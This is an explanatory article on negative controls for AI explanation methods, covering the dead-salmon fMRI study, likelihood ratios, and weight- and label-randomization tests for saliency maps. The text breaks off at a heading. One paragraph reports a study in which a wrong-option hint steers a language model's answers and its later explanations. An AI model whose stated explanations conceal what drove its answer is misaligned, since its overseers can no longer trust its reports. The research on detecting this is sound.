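# Testing whether an explanation method would explain anything it is asked to

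## What it means for a method to answer every question

An explanation method takes an AI model and a question about it and returns an account of what the model does or why. Engineers use such methods to find faults in models, and auditors use them to check whether a model decides on acceptable grounds. Many of these methods return something for every query, such as a heat map for any class of image, a direction for any concept, or a reason for any answer. The output may depend on the model and the question, or it may be much the same whatever the truth is. To find out which, researchers use negative controls, in which they run the method on cases known to lack the thing in question.

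### The salmon in the scanner

This field's most cited negative control comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the scanned volume into as many as 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. They then compared the scans taken during the photographs with those taken during rest.

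At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels they searched counted as active, and a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay inside the fish's brain cavity. Noise alone should push about eight voxels over that threshold, since eight thousand tests each carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxel remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. (Retellings sometimes improve on the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which carried the comparison over to AI, describes the voxels as predictive of emotional situations, but the test only set photographs against rest.)

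In the full paper, published in 2010 under the same title, Bennett and colleagues also counted how often studies in their field made the correction. In five journals in 2008, between a quarter and two fifths of the fMRI studies had not made it. By the time the project won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012, that share had dropped to 10%, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*. A 2023 article in the Journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, which Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) quotes, allows that the drop could be a coincidence rather than an effect of the salmon study.

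Scanning the fish revealed a fault in one step of the analysis, but it didn't make brain scanning worthless. The fault was visible because everybody knew the right answer beforehand, whereas in a living volunteer, activity in any region might have been real.

The correction also needed its own controls. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) analysed scans of people lying at rest as if the people had been doing a task. Some widely used methods that judge whole clusters of voxels still gave too many false positives after correction, partly because of bodily noise such as breathing and heartbeat. They estimate that at least 10% of some 23,000 published studies used the most problematic setting. A dead fish has no breathing or heartbeat, so an analysis could pass the salmon test and still fail on people. A control reveals more when the empty case closely resembles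 the real one in everything else.

### Networks and targets

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how each layer does this. Random initialization first sets the weights to random values, and training then gradually changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, but it still produces an output for any photograph or sentence it is given.

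An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a sentence. A network that chooses among options computes a final raw score, called a logit, for each option. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

The target of an explanation method is the thing it has to explain, such as a class ("why did the network label this photograph *dog*?"), a single neuron, a concept or an answer. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, describes explanation as a function that maps the thing explained to an output. This definition does not require the output to vary with the network or the target, so a program that returned the same picture for every query would satisfy it.

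The same review lists seven qualities of a good explanation. One of them, "Coverage", is that the method should produce an output for every query. This is reasonable as engineering, because users don't want a tool that fails on one photograph in ten. But it is a poor requirement for queries that rest on a false premise, such as which pixels show the dog in a photograph with no dog.

### Why an answer that always comes is no evidence

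Suppose a tool inspects a hiring model and returns "present" or "absent" for the use of applicants' age. Its makers try it on 100 models that use age, and it returns "present" for 95. Somebody else then tries it on 100 models that ignore age, and it returns "present" for 90.

An auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model discriminates by age, then runs the tool on it. The tool returns "present". Of the 185 test models that got this answer, 95 used age, so the auditor's estimate should rise to 95/185, or about 51%. If the tool had raised only 5 false alarms in 100, 95 of the 100 test models that got this answer would have used age, and the estimate should then rise to 95%.

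Medicine has a name for the quantity that separates these two tools. The positive likelihood ratio, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines it, is the probability of a positive test in someone who has the disease divided by the probability of a positive test in someone who does not. A ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

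| "Present" in 100 true cases | "Present" in 100 false cases | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 95 | 90 | 1.06 | 51% | 10.5% |
| 95 | 5 | 19 | 95% | 68% |

The top row is a tool that always returns "present". It never misses a true case, and its answer should change nobody's mind.

The two tools with 95 hits look identical if their makers show only successes. Examples in which the method finds a dog where there is a dog help estimate only the top half of the fraction, and estimating the bottom half requires negative controls. The tool in the middle row rarely answers "absent", but that answer justifies a much bigger shift than its usual one. It returns "absent" for 5 true cases and 10 false ones, so the answer should lower a 50% estimate to 33%.

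Real explanation methods usually return heat maps, scores or paragraphs rather than one word, but the same reasoning applies. We still compare how probable the output was if the claim is true with how probable it was if the claim is false. The hard part in practice is choosing the false cases. If they are all easy ones, where the target is absent and nothing resembles it, the measured false-alarm rate will make the tool look more reliable than it is.

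### Four things a control can change

A query to an explanation method has a model, a target and an input. An experimenter can change any one of these while holding the others fixed, and can also construct a case in which there is nothing to explain.

In one control, the experimenter keeps the question but replaces the network with a null model, a version with the relevant mechanism destroyed and the rest preserved. This tests whether the explanation depends on what the network learned. The simplest null model has the same architecture with random weights. Another is a network trained on shuffled labels, so that it had no true connection between inputs and labels to learn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder versions, such as randomizing one block of layers or taking a checkpoint from partway through training, and says researchers must report their choice because each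 version tests something different. For example, if a finding survives when the later layers have random weights, the earlier layers or the input may already have contained it. Few publications propose tests of this kind. Dembinsky and colleagues found five sources for randomizing a model's parameters and two for randomizing its training data, compared with 119 for comparing explanations with datasets where the right explanation is known.

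One test is whether the explanation changes when only the target changes. The experimenter keeps the same network and photograph but asks about *cat* instead of *dog*. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), an earlier review, calls this property target sensitivity and describes measuring it as the distance between the two explanations. It found that researchers had evaluated the property only for heat maps. If a method returns a score, the score for a target unrelated to the case provides an unrelated-target baseline. A score of 0.8 for the right concept means little if irrelevant concepts also get 0.8.

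Identical explanations count against a method only when there is independent reason to think the correct explanations differ. If a network uses the same patch of fur to recognise both dogs and cats, for example, then identical heat maps for the two are correct.

A method that describes what a network is computing as it reads a sentence should give a different description if the sentence is replaced with an unrelated one, or the activation with a vector of noise. If the description barely changes, it comes from something other than the input or activation, perhaps the wording of the question or what is usually true of such cases.

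**Whether there is anything to explain.** The salmon is an example of this control, which requires the method to output nothing, whereas the other controls require the output to change. According to one work cited in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, an explanation should be empty when the input contains no evidence for the target. This requirement conflicts with Coverage unless "no explanation" counts as an output. A method meets both requirements if it is capable of refusal, meaning it can signal in its output that it has no explanation. Many methods can't do this, so the experimenter has to look for a substitute, such as a score too low to take seriously.

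Other sciences have arrived at a similar list. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe placebo tests in the social sciences that swap the outcome, the treatment or the population for one where no effect should appear, and explain the need for positive controls, where an effect should certainly appear. In a search for drugs against bacterial films, one well gets no compound, to check that the film grows, and another gets an antibiotic that reliably stops it. Explanation methods need positive controls as well as placebo tests, because a method that always returned a blank would pass every test for false alarms.

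*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) audits classifiers that have a known target concept alongside a classifier trained on permuted labels. It requires the largest effect a method finds in the permuted-label classifier to be at most a quarter of the typical largest effect in the others.

### Comparing a result with many null results

One random network is a thin basis for comparison, because it might be an unusual one. A randomization test therefore builds many null models, say B of them, runs the full method on each, and counts how many give a result at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

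p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a method scores 0.80 on the trained network, and the experimenter also runs it on 20 random networks. If none of the 20 reaches 0.80, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest possible value with B = 20. If even one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the customary 0.05. With B = 100, the smallest possible value is about 0.0099.

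The added 1 counts the real result itself. If the trained network were no different from the null draws, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come top by chance once in B + 1 times. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1 and dividing the count by B raises the rate of false positives. With 20 null draws and a threshold of 0.05, the true rate becomes 2 in 21, nearly double the intended 1 in 20. Leaving out the 1 also produces p-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. In the paper's example, 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would yield about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect.

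The multiple-comparisons problem in the salmon study also arises when someone tests many parts of a network. Among 1,000 neurons that do nothing relevant, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005. A p-value that low requires at least 19,999 null models.

A small p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the 20 random networks in the example had all scored between 0.75 and 0.79, the trained network would still have p = 0.048, even though they would have scored nearly as high without any training.

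The choice of null matters as much as the arithmetic. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong option, then searched the activations for a direction that carried the hint into the model's later explanation of its answer. In the strongest case, intervening on that direction had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so the procedure could produce most of it without the true labels.

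### Specificity and its neighbours

All these controls measure specificity, which is how far a method's output depends on the stated target in the given model, so that it differs when the target is absent or swapped. (In medicine, the word has a narrower meaning, the share of healthy people who test negative.) Eftekharizadeh defines it as the effect of the real intervention minus the effect of a matched null. On this account, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for believing the claim, while failing leaves the claim "not established" rather than false, since the mechanism may exist somewhere the method did not test. *Negative controls*, on the use of such controls in medical statistics, adds that two opposing biases can cancel and make a faulty study appear sound.

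Specificity is easy to confuse with plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the meaningful highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights contained no information about how the model reached its output. Their more worrying case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

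The same paper defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most users want faithfulness, but it is much harder to test. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies whose conclusions vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Specificity is a weaker requirement. A method could respond perfectly to the target, highlighting ears for every *dog* and whiskers for every *cat*, while the network relied on the background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that a method must pass checks that randomize models and labels to count as an explanation, but can pass them and still be uninformative. But an experimenter can test specificity without knowing the model's true reasoning,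 because it is enough to know that two cases differ.

A method can be stable across reruns without being specific to its target. The program that returns one fixed picture for every query is perfectly stable and also has full Coverage. Stability still matters when measuring specificity, because if a method's heat maps for *dog* vary noticeably between runs, a difference between its maps for *dog* and *cat* may come from the same noise. The difference between targets shows that the target had an effect only if it exceeds the variation between reruns on a single target.

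## Saliency maps after the model's weights or labels are randomized

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a network's output, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. To test whether the map depends on what the network learned, researchers randomize the network's weights or train it on randomized labels, then check how much the map changes. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much it counts against a method if its maps stay largely the same.

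### From a class score to a heat map

The methods all start from one photograph and the logit for one class. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how fast the logit would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and maps this rate for every pixel. Backpropagation computes these rates by working from the output back to the pixels, multiplying the effects of the layers along the way. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their maps.

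Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients is a more careful version of the same idea. It needs a baseline image to stand for "nothing there", usually a black one, and the value for pixel i is

(pixel i − baseline pixel i) × the average gradient for pixel i on the straight line from the baseline to the photograph

These values add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the baseline.

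Guided backpropagation changes the backward computation. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary backward pass sends no gradient through a unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, which produces a much crisper picture.

Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, of where it responded. Grad-CAM weights each of the last layer's feature maps by the average gradient over that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap, which Guided Grad-CAM sharpens by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map.

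To show why a map ought to change with the weights, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use a model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is simply (w₁, w₂), so new weights mean a new map. Suppose that training produced the weights (3, −1), that we replace them with random ones, and that the input is (4, 0):

| | Trained weights (3, −1) | Random weights (−0.5, 2) |
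|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Input times gradient | (12, 0) | (−2, 0) |

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same values as the bottom row. The gradient's larger value moves from the first input to the second. The product of gradient and input stays on the first input, because the second input is zero whatever the weights. Only the product's sign and size change, and a picture that shows absolute values on a normalized colour scale hides both changes.

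### The two randomization tests

In their weight test, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized a trained network's weights and compared the maps before and after. They started with the top layer (the one nearest the output) and worked down until the whole network was random. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others unchanged. They randomized Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

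They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with and without the signs of the values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four results were within 0.002 of zero.

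The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed with the weights. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. For example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones and for a completely random version of that network.

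For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the maps kept their signs, but stayed high when only absolute values were compared. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks had been randomized. The product in the two-input example behaved the same way on a smaller scale.

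For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which required memorizing them. On new images it did no better than chance. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, and integrated gradients and input times gradient kept the digit's shape so clearly that an analyst could mistake their maps for legitimate ones. The paper gives the example of assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same, they never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

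An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The network's architecture is part of the reason. In a network with a single 3×3 filter followed by ReLU units, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but it changes at edges, which therefore show up even when the filter is random.

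Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests are unfit for debugging a model or explaining what it learned about inputs and labels. They allowed that we might still learn something about the architecture from the maps these methods produce.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a simple random network. The network has one layer of random filters, ReLU units, and random weights from those units to the class logits.

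For any small patch of the photograph, a unit switches on only if its filter points more toward the patch than away from it, which about half of the random filters do. Averaging those filters leaves a copy of the patch, because everything unrelated to the patch is as often positive as negative and cancels out.

The backward pass then multiplies each of these filters by its weight to the chosen logit. For the plain gradient, half of these weights are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, so the copies add up. This happens at every patch, so the map shows the photograph whichever class the user asked about. When the filters are small, fewer of them are enough for a good average. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand at most are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

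The theorem concerns random weights, and Nie and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to trained networks.

A different proof covers relatives of guided backpropagation, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among units in proportion to their contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that the product of a long chain of nonnegative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so anything that enters the top of the chain, including the effect of the upper layers' weights, can change the map's strength but not its pattern. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that guided backpropagation does not consist of nonnegative matrices, and proposes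 a theory with milder assumptions that covers both it and LRP.

### When the right map would have stayed the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that on the standard datasets, the correct maps for a trained and a random network may look alike. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map probably will too. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, could have the same problem.

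They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to the label. On the paired photographs, the maps from a random network covered both halves.

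This fits the theorem of Nie and colleagues, which predicts that guided backpropagation through a random network redraws everything in the image. Training does change the map, but the change is hard to see when the image shows a single centred object. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. Somebody with an ordinary photograph of a dog, however, still can't tell a redrawn dog from an explanation of the label *dog*. Since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the test on the new tasks, Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it is too weak to distinguish between methods.

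The mixed results for integrated gradients depend on the measure and the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the method on Inception with and without its final multiplication by the input. Without it, the SSIM score after randomization was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on. Signed rank correlation dropped to about zero for both versions at the first step, so the full version looks bad by SSIM but fine by rank correlation. On a language model that classified film reviews, both versions changed immediately, because the method sums many positive and negative values for each word and the input's pattern largely cancels out. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found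 that the method passes the cascading randomization test if the signs are kept.

The choice of randomization scheme can also affect the results. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the output when the input changes. For full integrated gradients, they changed the input by the whole difference between the photograph and the baseline. On Inception, the infidelity rose from about 3 to over 12 million partway through the cascade. They suspect that the new weights made the network's function much less smooth and its gradients noisier, and they warn that this depends on the randomization scheme. So some of the change in a map may come from noise in the randomized network. Adebayo and colleagues had tried two schemes and reached the same verdicts with both, so the verdicts may depend less on the scheme than the infidelity scores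 do.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues start from conflicting results on two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly under randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the highest-ranked regions first and measures how fast the class score falls. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the randomization test might be at fault.

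One problem with the randomization test is that noise scores well on it. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance between the maps from before and after randomization, and this factor is close to zero when the maps are unrelated. A method that returned fresh noise for every query would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which could explain part of their success on the test.

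Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strongly active units tend to stay influential, too. Binder and colleagues' theorem compares two equally large groups of units, one with activations at least ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's contribution is positive under random weights, the chance that the weak group contributes more is no more than about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, the logits for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the model had barely changed, its explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

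This defence is convincing for the early steps of the cascade but less so for the last, when every layer is random and no learned filters remain to preserve anything. Guided backpropagation failed at that step too. The blurring test isn't neutral either, as Binder and colleagues partly concede, because it feeds the network implausible images. A map that merely redraws the object could also do well in this test, since blurring the object lowers the class score however the object was found.

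They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomization affected the explanation, not to rank methods. They also suggest three ways to make the test more informative: comparing only the parts of the image to which the model still responds, excluding what travels through skip connections, or randomizing from the bottom up. Each needs tailoring to the architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

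### Repairs, and how papers now run the test

Another response was to change the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all class logits, not just the chosen class's, to decide which pixels to set to zero. With this change, input times gradient and LRP pass the checks. Passing alone doesn't show that the new maps are more faithful, given what Binder and colleagues found about noise.

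The similarity score needs a baseline. A correlation of 0.3 between the maps of a trained and a random network could be high or low, depending on how similar two random networks' maps are. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) measured both for a weather-forecasting network. They randomized all its weights with five different seeds, then applied integrated gradients to the trained network and each random one for forecasts made during Hurricane Laura in 2020. The trained network's explanations were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other, in both the maps and the ranking of input variables. Results for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 of the worst ones agreed. Training had therefore moved the explanations away from what the architecture and the weather data produce on their own. The researchers also compared the explanations with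 the raw input and found almost no similarity in the spatial patterns, but some in the sizes of the variables.

This comparison catches the noise generator that the original test would pass, because its trained-to-random and random-to-random similarities would both be near zero. But similarities that match don't prove that a method ignores the weights. The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, and with many inputs, two random sets of weights are about as unrelated to each other as either is to the trained set. Five random networks are also too few for a strong significance test. If each counts as one null draw, as in the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, the p-value can't be below 1/6. Lucatelli and colleagues ran their significance tests across forecasts instead, so those tests give little information about how much random networks vary.

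*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the maps. It treats an explanation as a probability distribution over routes from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between two such distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the cascade, the distance soon reached the level the paper found for fully random models. But for one version of LRP on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the maps' unsigned rank correlation was still 0.454 when the whole network was random. The paper infers that information about the weights is lost between the calculation and the map, but acknowledges that the map, which is all users see, still fails the test.

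Most recent papers run the test in its original form, and their results are hard to compare. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases in photographs, reports the whole cascade for 40 images. The figures are rank correlations with the map of the trained network:

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (top layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
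| and blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that its good scores for locating diseased spots should be discounted accordingly. But the high figures come from the top two rows, where most of the network is intact. By Binder and colleagues' argument, a faithful map might also stay similar in those rows. Once the whole network is random, the two methods differ by only 0.08.

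*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) interprets a higher figure more favorably. Its maps for a steering network still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals at full randomization, and it concludes that they depend substantially on the trained weights, with the rest due to the geometry of the input. No agreed threshold settles which interpretation is right, and neither paper gives a random-to-random figure to show how much similarity to expect.

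The choice of similarity measure can change whether a method passes the test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a medical image classifier fail by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the original maps and those made after full randomization. They pass by rank correlation, which was negative, and by the overlap between the top tenth of patches, which was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values because it can stay high when the order of the pixels changes. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) rank their two pixels in opposite order but have a cosine of 0.98. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise found that randomizing the classification layer reduced rank correlation faster than ordinary correlation.

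*LAYER* (2025), which studies the tissues involved in low back pain, uses the weakest version of the test in these papers. It counts a drop in the average size of the saliency values as a pass, but random weights can shrink every value without changing the pattern. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a poor result for a method of its own. After the last three layers were randomized, the method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper cites the test's known shortcomings and treats it as one diagnostic among others, which seems fair when so few layers were randomized.

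*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) makes a better case for its own method. It randomized all the weights and reran the whole procedure on 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.28, the cosine similarity was 0.36, and the regions selected before and after randomization shared only 4% of their combined area.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing the randomization test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but methods that depend on the weights can still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even a map that responds to every change in the weights may not show what the network would do if the input changed.

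Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. The plain gradient is not complete.

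Suppose a user wants to know how a model responds to one feature near its present value, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan. The user looks at the feature's attribution and applies any decision rule at all. The theorem gives

lowest true-positive rate over all models ≤ highest false-positive rate over all models

A coin flip achieves equality. In the terms used for the hiring tool earlier, no rule can guarantee a likelihood ratio above 1.

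The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models includes models that show either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. These methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't satisfy it.

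Two models with one feature each illustrate the proof. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its present value 10. Model A's output rises in a straight line from −5 at 0 to −1 at 9, then rises by 1 per unit to 0 at 10. Model B's output rises in a straight line from −5 at 0 to 1 at 9, then falls by 1 per unit to 0 at 10. Under completeness, the feature gets the same attribution in both models, 0 − (−5) = 5, even though increasing it raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradient at 10 distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer such questions correctly when the change is small enough.

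The theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better than guessing on every model in a rich class, but the networks people actually train may be easier. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method could tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about how heat maps perform when people read them by region, as they usually do. The theorem itself does extend to groups of features.

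Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray affects the output, one can change those pixels many times and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations will detect more than 90% of the models whose output shifts by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The test will produce no false alarms.

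## Heat maps and optimized images for any target

Randomizing a network's weights tests whether a heat map depends on the model. The map should also depend on the class the user asks about. A network trained on ImageNet has a logit for each of 1,000 classes. Every logit has a gradient, so a user can request 1,000 maps of one photograph, nearly all of them for things the photograph doesn't contain.

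*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog. One is labeled as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a transverse flute, but they look essentially the same. Rudin allows that such maps can show which parts of an image the network ignores, but they don't show what it does with the rest. She also objects to demonstrating a method only on the correct label. The maps for every class could be identical even if the model were always wrong, and readers who saw only the husky map would trust both the map and the model.

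The software that displays the maps makes this worse. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, as *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* mentions. If the scores for *flute* were a thousand times smaller than those for *husky*, the brightest spot would still have the same colour in both pictures. Very low scores could have taken the place of a refusal, but the user never sees them.

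### How a map loses the class

A method is class-insensitive if its heat map stays much the same when the class changes. Methods that work backward from the output use the choice of class only to set the starting vector. The rank-1 proof in *When Explanations Lie* therefore covers changes of class as well as changes to the upper layers' weights.

Suppose each layer has two units, and the backward pass sends 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. The map for *cat* starts as (1, 0) and the map for *dog* as (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after 16 the two maps agree to ten decimal places. Real convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly across an image, because each filter covers only a small patch.

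*When Explanations Lie* measured the effect on 200 images by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including guided backpropagation and common versions of LRP, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backward rules that did not converge. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the convergence. They suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard datasets have one kind of object per image, and because it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable explanation.

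Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, but its maps for different classes can match for another reason. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Finer-CAM* that when Grad-CAM uses the layer just before a linear classifier, it weights each feature map in proportion to the classifier's own weight for the chosen class. Two classes with similar classifier weights therefore get similar maps. In their example, a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for that species and for the grandala, a similar-looking blue bird, are nearly identical.

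Most pairs of classes have dissimilar weights, so similar weights can't be the whole explanation for a husky and a flute. But every Grad-CAM map of a given photograph combines the same feature maps. If most of those are active on the dog but not on the background, most combinations of them will highlight the dog.

The choice of layer also matters. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) found that features are less class-specific in layers closer to the input. In these earlier layers, the gradient's variation across locations distinguishes one class from another, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all locations and so loses that variation.

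### Measuring the difference between two classes

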